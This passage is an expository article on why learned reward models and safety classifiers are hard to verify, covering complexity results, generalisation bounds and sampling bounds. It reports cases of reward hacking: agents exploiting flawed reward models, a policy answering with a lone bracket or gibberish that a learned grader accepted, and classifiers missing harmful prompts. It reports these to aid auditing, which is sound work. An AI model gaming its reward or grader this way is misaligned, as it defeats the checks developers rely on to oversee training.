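# The computational complexity of verifying learned reward models and constraint classifiers

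## What would it mean to verify a learned reward model or constraint classifier?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good each piece of an AI system's behaviour is. Developers train it on human judgements because, for most tasks, nobody can write down a formula for "good". A constraint classifier is a neural network that separates permitted from forbidden behaviour by scoring how unsafe each input looks and flagging inputs whose score reaches a threshold. Verifying either network means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs can require an enormous amount of computation, and computational complexity theory describes how that amount grows with the size of the network.

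A proof is worth wanting because of how developers use these networks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reward model learns from human feedback and an agent then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to collect as much of the modelled reward as it can. The agent's training is in effect a search for high-scoring behaviour, so if some bad behaviour scores highly, the search may well find it. This happened in an early experiment with the video game Pong, where a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of the run had learned only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

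Constraint classifiers address a different failure, in which an agent accepts a large negative reward because it can make up for it with larger positive rewards later. Leike and colleagues suggested preventing this by learning "side-constraints" that block the action outright. The same paper lists formal verification, meaning machine-checkable proof, among the ways people might come to trust a learned reward function.

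### How people train the two networks

People find it hard to give consistent scores out of ten, and much easier to say which of two things they prefer. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, as the canonical starting point. Write R(y) for the score that the network gives to item y. The model assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

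P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(y₁) / (exp R(y₁) + exp R(y₂)) = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. If the person in fact chose y₁, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)).

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss small. A pair with equal scores has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.05, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 3.05.

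For language models, the items are responses to a prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical reward model as a transformer (the architecture behind today's chatbots) that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. *OR Else* (2026) gives a small, fully specified example. Its reward model uses a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which computes 2,048 numbers at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the response. Those numbers are fed into a small trainable network with 512 hidden units, which was trained on 8,000 preference pairs. The preference labels need not come directly from people. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a carefully prompted language model often supplies some or all of them.

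In robotics, the items are stretches of movement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments. With 900 such comparisons, collected in less than an hour, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. Their reward model for these robots had only two layers of 64 units. Current models are larger and work on real robots. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used a transformer that scores a robot arm's work along axes people name in plain language, such as speed or carefulness. *Robometer* (2026) combines comparisons with progress labels over more than a million trajectories.

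The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The problem is slightly worse for language models because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own shift. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. Any proof that bad inputs score below some threshold must first deal with this.

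Constraint classifiers learn from single labelled examples. Each training input x comes with a label z, equal to 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and the network outputs a number C(x) between 0 and 1. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

loss = −z log C(x) − (1 − z) log(1 − C(x)),

which is small when C(x) is near 1 on unsafe examples and near 0 on safe ones. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three such classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to catch harmful text. A robot's classifier would take states or actions in place of text, with labels for which of them could end in an accident. Leike and colleagues expected the techniques for training reward models to carry over, at the price of asking more of the human, who has to know which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome.

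### One logical form for both requirements

Let X be the set of inputs under consideration. The two requirements are then:

- No spurious high reward: for all x in X, if x is bad then R(x) ≤ τ.
- Sound classifier: for all x in X, if x is unsafe then C(x) ≥ t.

The first line rules out spurious high-reward inputs, which are bad inputs with R(x) > τ. The second rules out unsafe inputs that the classifier fails to flag. Substituting R(x) = −C(x) and τ = −t, and replacing "unsafe" with "bad", turns the second line into the first, so the two requirements are mathematically the same and any procedure that can check one can check the other.

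Neither line has a definite meaning until someone supplies a region, a threshold and a specification, which states precisely which inputs are bad or unsafe and what the network must do on them. For a robot, the region X might be a box, with a lowest and highest value for each sensor reading. For a language model, it might be every prompt and response up to 512 tokens long, which is a finite but extremely large set.

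With a lower threshold t, a classifier can catch more harmful inputs but may also flag more harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on 200 records, half of them harmful. At a threshold of 0.48, it caught 86% of the harmful records, and 93% of the records it flagged were harmful. At 0.13, it caught all the harmful records, but only 63% of those it flagged were harmful. Lowering t makes soundness easier to achieve, and at t = 0 the classifier is trivially sound because it flags everything. Similarly, a reward model that gives every input the same low score trivially passes its test. A proof of either property therefore complements a measurement of accuracy but can't replace it.

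For a reward model, the threshold also has to account for the free shift. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean zero and a constant spread, so τ could be stated as a number of standard deviations above the mean. With language models, it is safer to compare responses to the same prompt and require that no bad response outscore a reference response, such as a polite refusal. The shift then cancels. This requirement involves two runs of the network instead of one, but its logical form is the same.

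The specification is by far the hardest of the three to supply. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably would not need a neural network to classify it. The same is true of "harmful" and "good". A later section covers what people use in place of such definitions. For now, suppose that "bad" is something a computer can check quickly, such as a speed above a limit.

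Control engineers already work with specifications of this kind. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) trains a network to mark out a set of states in which a machine can stay safe. One condition is that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint. Equivalently, every state that violates the constraint must lie outside the set, which is the sound-classifier requirement. A solver searches for states that violate the conditions, and training ends when the solver can prove there are none. The network learns a quantity from control theory rather than human labels, but the logical form of the specification doesn't depend on how the weights were learned.

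### What a verifier does

An input that violates the requirement is a counterexample. A verifier is a procedure that takes the network, the region, the threshold and the specification, and tries to return either a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Testing can find counterexamples, but passing tests is not a proof unless the tests cover all of X.

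Tests can sometimes cover every input to which a requirement applies. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token response to a single prompt, about 128,000 tokens for the reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. If someone had also labeled each token good or bad, checking the scores against the labels would have been a sound and complete way to verify the requirement for one-token responses to that prompt. This method is impractical for even slightly longer responses, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ responses of ten tokens.

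A classifier is sound if it lets no unsafe input through, while a verifier is sound if it issues no false proofs. Kezins and colleagues had a sound verifier and unsound classifiers. They took the internal vectors that each classifier computes for known harmful prompts, drew boxes around those vectors, and checked whether the final layer scores every point in each box above the threshold. That layer is a weighted sum followed by σ, so they could compute the lowest score in a box exactly by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. In every configuration they tried, at least one box contained a point that scored below the threshold. Such a point need not correspond to an actual prompt, but they also found known harmful prompts in their own data that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in use, so the classifiers did fail on real prompts.

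Most of what follows concerns ReLU networks, for which the theory is cleanest. A ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. A ReLU network consists of layers of these units, followed by a final weighted sum. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. For all inputs with the same pattern, each unit either outputs zero or acts as a linear function, so the whole network is linear. The network's graph is therefore made of flat pieces, one for each pattern that occurs.

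Some real reward models fit this description. The trainable part in *OR Else* is a ReLU network. Christiano and colleagues' robot reward model used "leaky" units, which output 0.01z instead of zero when z is negative. Such a unit equals 0.01z + 0.99 max(0, z), so the model can be rewritten as a ReLU network. A full transformer is not a ReLU network and needs separate treatment.

### A reward network small enough to check by hand

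Suppose a robot arm carries toast to a plate. The reward model sees two numbers, the grip force x₁ and the speed x₂, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The people who compared clips saw only slow and moderate movements. They preferred faster to slower, and a firm grip to a loose one, up to the point where the toast breaks. Suppose training produced

R(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − ½) − 3 max(0, 2x₁ − 1).

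The first unit rewards grip and speed, and the second penalises grip above one half. Let X be the whole square and τ = 1.5, and call an input bad when x₂ ≥ ¾ (a speed high enough to hurt someone).

Two units allow four activation patterns, but only three can occur here, which leaves three pieces. The second unit is on only when x₁ exceeds ½, and then x₁ + x₂ also exceeds ½, so the first unit is on too.

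| Units on | Part of the square | R on this piece | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½ | 0 | 0 |
| first only | x₁ ≤ ½ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ ½ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 2, at (½, 1) |
| both | x₁ ≥ ½ | 2 − 4x₁ + 2x₂ | 2, at (½, 1) |

A linear function on a polygon is largest at one of the corners, so it is enough to evaluate R at the corners of each piece. The maximum over the square is 2, at half grip and full speed. That input is bad and scores above 1.5, so it is a counterexample to the requirement.

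The bad inputs form a strip along the top of the square. At the strip's four corners, R equals ½, −½, 1 and 0, all well below the threshold, so a tester who checked only the corners would have missed the violation. It occurs in the middle of an edge, where the second unit switches on.

If we raise τ to 2, the requirement holds, and the table is a proof certificate, an object that lets a third party quickly check that the property is true for every input. Adding 1 to the network's output raises the maximum to 3, so the requirement fails again, even though the Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change and the same preference data therefore support both networks equally well.

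Bounding each unit separately takes less computation than working through the pieces. The first unit never exceeds 1.5 on the square and the second is never below 0, so R is at most 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3. This is a relaxation, a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. The bound is correct, so a verifier that relies on it is sound, though incomplete. For τ = 2.5, the requirement is true, but the verifier can't prove it from a bound of 3. The bound is loose because it combines two extremes that never occur together. The first unit reaches 1.5 only at x₁ = 1, where the second is fully on and so isn't 0.

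Complete verifiers avoid the slack by encoding the network exactly. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes the standard method, which is to write the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints and solve them with a general-purpose solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

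Three pieces are easy to check one by one, but the robot reward model of Christiano and colleagues has 128 units and so up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸. The 512 units in *OR Else* allow up to 2⁵¹² patterns, and every one of them occurs somewhere in the input space if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, as one would expect with 2,048 inputs. Listing that many pieces is infeasible, and whether some faster method always works is a question about complexity classes.

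P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This is roughly what computer scientists mean by "efficient". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if that evidence is hard to find.

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), the setting a = true, b = false, c = true works, and checking it is quick. Finding such a setting can take much longer, since n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings to try.

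The class coNP instead contains the problems whose no answers have short evidence. For example, "Is this formula false under every setting?" is in coNP because a single setting that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no. A yes answer has no obvious evidence that is similarly short.

Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast translations of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. An efficient algorithm for the second problem would therefore also solve the first. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would prove P = NP, which very few people expect. The coNP-complete problems are defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP.

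If a ReLU reward model has a spurious high-reward input in X, the input itself is evidence of this. A verifier can check it by running the network once, confirming that the input lies in X and is bad, and comparing its score with τ. An input made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits, so the verifier can use the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per unit. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, a problem of satisfying linear inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore in NP.

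To certify the model, we must prove that no such input exists. A counterexample shows that the answer is no, so certification is a coNP-type question. The same holds for constraint classifiers, where a counterexample is an unsafe input that scores below t. A final σ makes no difference, because we can compare its input with a correspondingly shifted threshold. Bollig shows that for ReLU networks with linear specifications, finding a violating input is NP-complete and certifying that there is none is coNP-complete. The proof, given later, encodes a satisfiability formula in the weights of a network.

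These results assume that a computer can quickly check whether an output is "bad", which it cannot do if "bad" means "a thoughtful person would object to this". Leike and colleagues suggested that a second learned model could supply the specification, but acknowledged that the proof would then be only as useful as that model is accurate. The results also describe the worst case over all ReLU networks, so a particular trained network may be far easier to verify. The boxes of Kezins and colleagues were easier because a single weighted sum has no patterns to search through.

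A counterexample to a safety claim is always short, since it is a single prompt or robot state that anyone with the network can run, but a certificate proving the claim may have to be very long. Unless NP = coNP, which most theorists also doubt, some ReLU reward models have no spurious high-reward inputs, yet no short certificate of that fact exists in any proof system.

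## Why does a good fit to the training data not settle the question?

Training makes a loss small on average over the examples at hand. Held-out accuracy, which developers measure on examples they kept out of training, is an average too. An audit asks about every input in a region. Write D for the distribution that the examples come from. For a reward model, the two statements are:

- Fitting: R ranks a random pair from D wrongly with probability at most ε.
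- Auditing: for all x in X, if x is bad then R(x) ≤ τ.

The first statement allows mistakes that are rare under D and any behavior on inputs that D never produces, while the second allows no exceptions.

The toast-carrying network from the previous section met its requirement when τ was 2. Suppose we add to its output the term

5 max(0, 1 − (|x₁ − 0.3| + |x₂ − 0.9|) / 0.0007).

Five extra ReLU units can compute this, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The term is zero except in a diamond around grip 0.3 and speed 0.9, which covers about one millionth of the square. At the centre of the diamond, which is a bad input, the score rises from 1.4 to 6.4, so the new network fails the audit. But unless a training or test example lies in the diamond, the old and new networks have the same training loss and test accuracy, and no method that uses only those numbers can tell them apart. The same trick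 works on a constraint classifier, where subtracting a narrow spike around one unsafe input stops the classifier from flagging it.

Nobody expects training to produce such a neat diamond. The example only shows that a good fit doesn't exclude one.

### What a generalisation bound covers

Learning theory does give guarantees about unseen data. Suppose a network misjudges a fraction ê of m held-out examples, all independent draws from D, and let e be its error rate over the whole of D. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

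e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012. So if a reward model misranks 5% of 10,000 held-out pairs, we can be 95% confident that it misranks at most 6.2% of all pairs from D.

Training error needs a weaker bound, because training chose the network with those very examples in view. The bound must then hold for all H networks that training could have chosen, which adds a term:

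e ≤ ê + √( (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The trainable part of the reward model in *OR Else* has about 1.05 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, ln H is about 11.6 million, and with 8,000 training pairs the square root comes to about 27. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Theorists have other ways to measure the size of a class besides counting its members, and some give much tighter bounds, but these are still bounds on e, which is an average over D.

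Even if we know that e is at most 6.2%, we don't know which pairs the model misranks or how large its errors are, since a misranked pair counts once whether the score is off by 0.1 or by 100. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from D, and once an agent trains against the reward model, the agent's behavior determines the inputs.

### Why an optimiser finds rare failures

If a random input lands in a failure set with probability p, then at least one of N independent inputs lands there with probability

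1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Take p to be one in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of hitting the set, so the reward model would very probably pass. With a million inputs the chance is about 63%. (How many tests would be enough is the subject of the next section.)

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use a reward model, draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If failures outscore all other responses, the procedure returns a failure whenever the sample contains one. When failures occur once in a million responses and N is a million, the final answer is a failure 63% of the time. A tester who averaged the scores of the same million responses would hardly notice the failures.

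Reinforcement learning can concentrate on failures even more strongly. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and they measure the drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy gives response y the probability

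π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) / Z,

where π_base is the original model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's probability thus grows exponentially with its score.

Now suppose all ordinary responses score 0 and a one-in-a-million set of bad responses scores 1.38. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means that a bad response is preferred to an ordinary one only 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^13.8, or about a million, so the trained policy produces bad responses about half the time. With λ = 0.05, the factor is about a trillion, and almost all of the policy's responses are bad. With λ = 1, the factor is only about 4, and bad responses stay very rare. The effect of a rare failure therefore depends on how strongly the policy is optimised.

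The same pressure applies to a constraint classifier whenever the most rewarding actions are unsafe. The agent loses the reward for unsafe actions that the classifier blocks but keeps it for those the classifier misses, so training favours the missed ones.

Researchers saw this pattern well before they had theorems about it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the true reward first rose with the modelled reward, then suddenly collapsed while the modelled reward kept rising. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted scaling laws to this "overoptimisation" in language models.

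### Low error and low regret

The regret of a policy is how much less true reward it earns on average than a policy trained on the true reward. A reward model with a small average error can still lead to large regret, even with the numbers above. Suppose the true reward of a bad response is −10 but the reward model gives it 1.38, and every other response is correctly scored at 0. The reward model's average error over the original model's responses is then about 0.00001. With λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives a bad response half the time, so its average true reward is −5. Training on the true reward would have earned 0, so the regret is 5.

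Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if both rewards are bounded and training finds the ideal policy, the regret is at most the product of a constant, the spread of the true reward, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's responses. This bound is useful only if the constant is small. When all scores lie between −B and B, their proof allows it to be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ. For B = 1 and λ = 1 that is about 7, so a small error does guarantee small regret. For B = 1 and λ = 0.1 it is about 5 billion. They also show that averaging n reward models shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the models' errors cancel out on average at every response. Averaging a hundred models would therefore reduce the error tenfold, which is far too little to offset a factor of 5 billion. Models that learned from the same flawed data may well share their errors, and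 averaging would not remove those.

Fitting preference data well may not even make the average error small. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers with other helpful answers and refusals with other refusals, but never one kind with the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that we can add any number M to the score of every helpful answer and subtract M from every refusal without changing any Bradley-Terry probability in the data. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with an arbitrarily large error. This is worse than the free shift for each prompt, because it can change the order of responses to the same prompt. A requirement that no bad response outscore a polite refusal depends on exactly the comparisons these annotators never made. Including some comparisons between the two kinds would determine the offset.

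Skalse and colleagues require more than low regret. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward function that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen seems harmless, because among fixed cleaning plans it never strictly prefers the truly worse one.

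Two reward functions that never disagree about deterministic policies can still disagree once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot is paid 1 for cleaning the attic and nothing for the kitchen, while the true reward is 1 for each room. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both measures. A policy that tosses a coin and cleans either both rooms or just the kitchen averages a paid reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the paid reward favours the first policy and the true reward favours the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are always hackable in this way unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, and if two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction,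 some change raises one and lowers the other. The theorem establishes only that such a pair of policies exists, and an optimiser may never move from the better one to the worse.

In each of five simulated environments, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, took a reward that correlated with the true one on ordinary behaviour and optimised it without restraint. In all five, true reward fell below that of the ordinary policy they had started from. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drove like people. The optimised cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In the language-model environment, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The "true" reward there was itself a larger reward model, which they found could also be hacked with enough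 optimisation.

They also prove a lower bound that holds when the policy stays close to ordinary behaviour. Let c be the correlation between modelled and true reward on that behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( modelled gain − √((1 − c²) χ²) ),

where χ² is a measure of drift that, unlike the KL divergence, grows very fast when a policy does things that used to be rare. A policy that drops half of its old behaviour and doubles the rest has χ² = 1. With c = 0.99, the amount to subtract is then 0.14, and a modest modelled gain guarantees a real one. A policy that puts half its responses into a one-in-a-million set has χ² of about 250,000. The amount to subtract is then about 70 standard deviations, so the bound offers no practical protection. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised this kind of drift, the best setting in each environment did beat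 the starting policy on true reward. That is good evidence for restrained optimisation, but the guarantee still concerns average reward, and a policy can improve on average while some of its actions are unsafe.

### Reward models that pass one test and fail another

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether real reward models, as opposed to contrived ones, have serious failures near the data. They took ten leading models and started with RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score. They then rewrote its examples in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some rewrites paraphrased the text or added typing errors, while others put ten quotation marks around it or appended "and true is true" several times.

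The clearest failure involved mathematics problems. In RewardBench, every correct solution gives its final answer in a typeset box, and every incorrect one gives it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The rule "the boxed answer is right" always holds on the original data, so a network that partly relies on it has a very low error under D. Some of the more adversarial rewrites pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate of the seven classifier-type models lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

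A wrong ranking doesn't necessarily reveal a spurious high-reward input, since both responses may score below τ. But Wu and colleagues designed the rewrites by hand without targeting any particular model, and they expect a targeted search to do more damage. They also trained reward models with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On a set of difficult conversations, this cut the loss of accuracy under rewriting from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7, but also lowered accuracy on the original examples from 70.6% to 66.4%. This shows greater robustness only on average, over a wider set of inputs.

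*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an optimiser does the searching. It studies programs and networks that check whether a language model's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. The field calls these verifiers, but "graders" is clearer because they prove nothing about a network. Graders built from hand-written rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones because of unfamiliar formatting. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model reconsider the answers the rules had rejected.

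They further trained one such model to grade, and it improved on the static test. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. Then they used it as the source of reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model. To see whether the reward was honest, they had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. (GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on a separate sample.)

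For about 450 iterations the two rewards moved together. Then the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's reward fell sharply. The model had learned to answer with a single opening curly bracket or long stretches of gibberish, and the grader accepted both. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the rules alone. Training with the same small grader before its extra training gave 57.3%, even though the extra training had made the grader more accurate.

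Not every learned grader was exploited during training. One that outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout. But when Huang and colleagues tried prepared tricks on 471 problems, one family of tricks fooled that grader 1.1% of the time, or about five times. It therefore fails an audit that allows no wrong answer through, even though the training run never exploited these failures. Stray symbols fooled the small model, before its extra training, on 23.6% of the problems, yet no hacking appeared when it supplied the reward. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might find it.

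### Fitting can succeed without producing a certificate

Fitting a network is computationally hard in the worst case. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem of deciding whether a network with one layer of ReLU units has weights that bring the total error on given data down to a target. It proves this problem complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce efficiently to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. ∃ℝ contains every problem in NP and, most theorists believe, harder ones too. The result holds even for two inputs, two outputs and a target error of zero. Some rational data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. An earlier proof by Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow required specially designed architectures. *The Existential Theory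 of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists that proof as the first for this problem without preset weights.

This result may not carry over fully to reward models and constraint classifiers, which usually have one output. Bertschinger and colleagues note that with one output the problem drops to NP-complete. Their theorem also concerns data with numerical labels that a network can fit exactly, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss compares pairs and never reaches zero, so hardness for preference training would need its own proof.

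In practice, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, fits networks with millions of units. It has no general guarantee of success, but developers don't need the best possible weights, and their data are not worst-case problems. Using a larger network also helps. A network with one hidden layer and more hidden units than data points can fit any data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different labels.

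Gradient descent can handle a problem this hard, but that doesn't mean it can handle the audit, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The question in fitting is whether good weights exist, and any that gradient descent finds are evidence that they do. Anyone can check them by running the network on the training examples and adding up the losses. That check uses only the training examples, so the result is the same for the toast network with the diamond as for the one without.

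Gradient descent can also search for counterexamples, by holding the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the score. But a search that finds none may have stopped at a local peak. On the altered toast network, nearly every upward path misses the diamond because the extra term is flat outside it. A typical search climbs to half grip and full speed, where the score is exactly 2, and stops without finding a violation.

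## How many test inputs would certify one?

A search can prove something if it covers every input. Christian and colleagues ran such a search on ten reward models, scoring every one-token response to the single prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Even models from the same developer ranked the tokens quite differently. Most models scored common words higher than rare ones. Asking for the worst thing instead didn't reverse the rankings, since many tokens scored poorly as answers to both questions. Some words for groups of people ranked near the bottom.

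Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of the disagreement to the language models from which the reward models were built. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built from Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", while the one built from Gemma scored "Love" higher. The study covered 54 wordings of the question, but most of its comparisons used words from two psychological word lists of 263 and 2,040 words.

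The table shows how the time needed for a full search grows with response length, for one prompt and a computer that scores 10,000 responses a second.

| Tokens in the response | Vocabulary of 128,000 | Vocabulary of 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 responses, 13 seconds | 256,000 responses, 26 seconds |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ responses, 19 days | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ responses, 76 days |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ responses, 6,600 years | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ responses, 53,000 years |

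Testing every one-token response also gives little information about three-token responses. On the smallest of the ten models, the best single token scored about 4.6. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues then used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and found a three-token response that scored 9.4. So a bound of 5 that holds for all 256,000 one-token responses to that prompt fails at three tokens. Many of the highest-scoring strings weren't grammatical. For a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, the model gave 7.5 to a string of about twenty tokens that ended "This famous response WINS!"

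### What a clean random sample shows

An auditor who can't test every input can test a random sample. Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so after n clean tests we can say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to safety tests of language models and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound holds for any test with a pass-or-fail result, including tests of reward models and constraint classifiers.

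If a constraint classifier flags all 520 prompts in a test set of harmful requests (the size of AdvBench, a popular benchmark), the bound on its miss rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is roughly ten times tighter than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because it uses the fact that there were no failures. But if a million harmful prompts a day arrived from the same distribution, up to 5,700 could still get through. A classifier that misses one harmful prompt in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time.

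The auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000, and about three million to rule out one in a million. Three million uniformly random inputs would also give a 95% chance of hitting the diamond added to the toast network. Knowing the specification helps a little, because only inputs with speed above ¾ can be bad. Sampling from that quarter of the square cuts the number to about 760,000.

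These figures assume that the tests are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives a standard rough correction for this. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound on the miss rate rises to about 2%.

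Like the bounds in the previous section, this one applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to real users' queries, and attackers' prompts may differ from both. Three million tests without a failure on the original model's responses would bound a reward model's failure rate at one in a million, but a strongly optimised policy could still fail half the time, as in the previous section's example.

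Someone or something also has to recognise each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/n limit and advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. If another language model judges the responses, the bound covers only the failures that model detects.

### Certificates made of examples

We can sometimes prove more with chosen examples than with random ones. Two examples are enough to determine a function of one variable if we know it is linear, but if it could be any function, we have to test every input in its domain. How much we can prove from examples therefore depends on which other functions are possible.

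*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) makes this precise for functions that take n bits and answer yes or no. "Yes" can mean that a constraint classifier flags the input, or that a reward model's score exceeds τ. Let H be the class of functions that the network might compute, and f the intended one. An example certificate is a set of inputs, labelled with f's answers, such that every function in H that agrees with f on these inputs agrees with it on every input.

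Their lower bounds all use the same counting argument. Suppose H contains k "deceivers", functions that each differ from f on at least one input, and no two of them differ from f on the same input. Each example then rules out at most one deceiver. With fewer than k examples, at least one deceiver agrees with f on all of them but differs from f elsewhere, so every example certificate must contain at least k examples.

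What remains is to find many deceivers in a realistic class. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis start with circuits of threshold gates. Such a gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Take any circuit with s gates and at least two layers, and let f be the function it computes. The construction goes as follows:

1. Choose t of the n input bits, and sort the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks according to the values of those bits.
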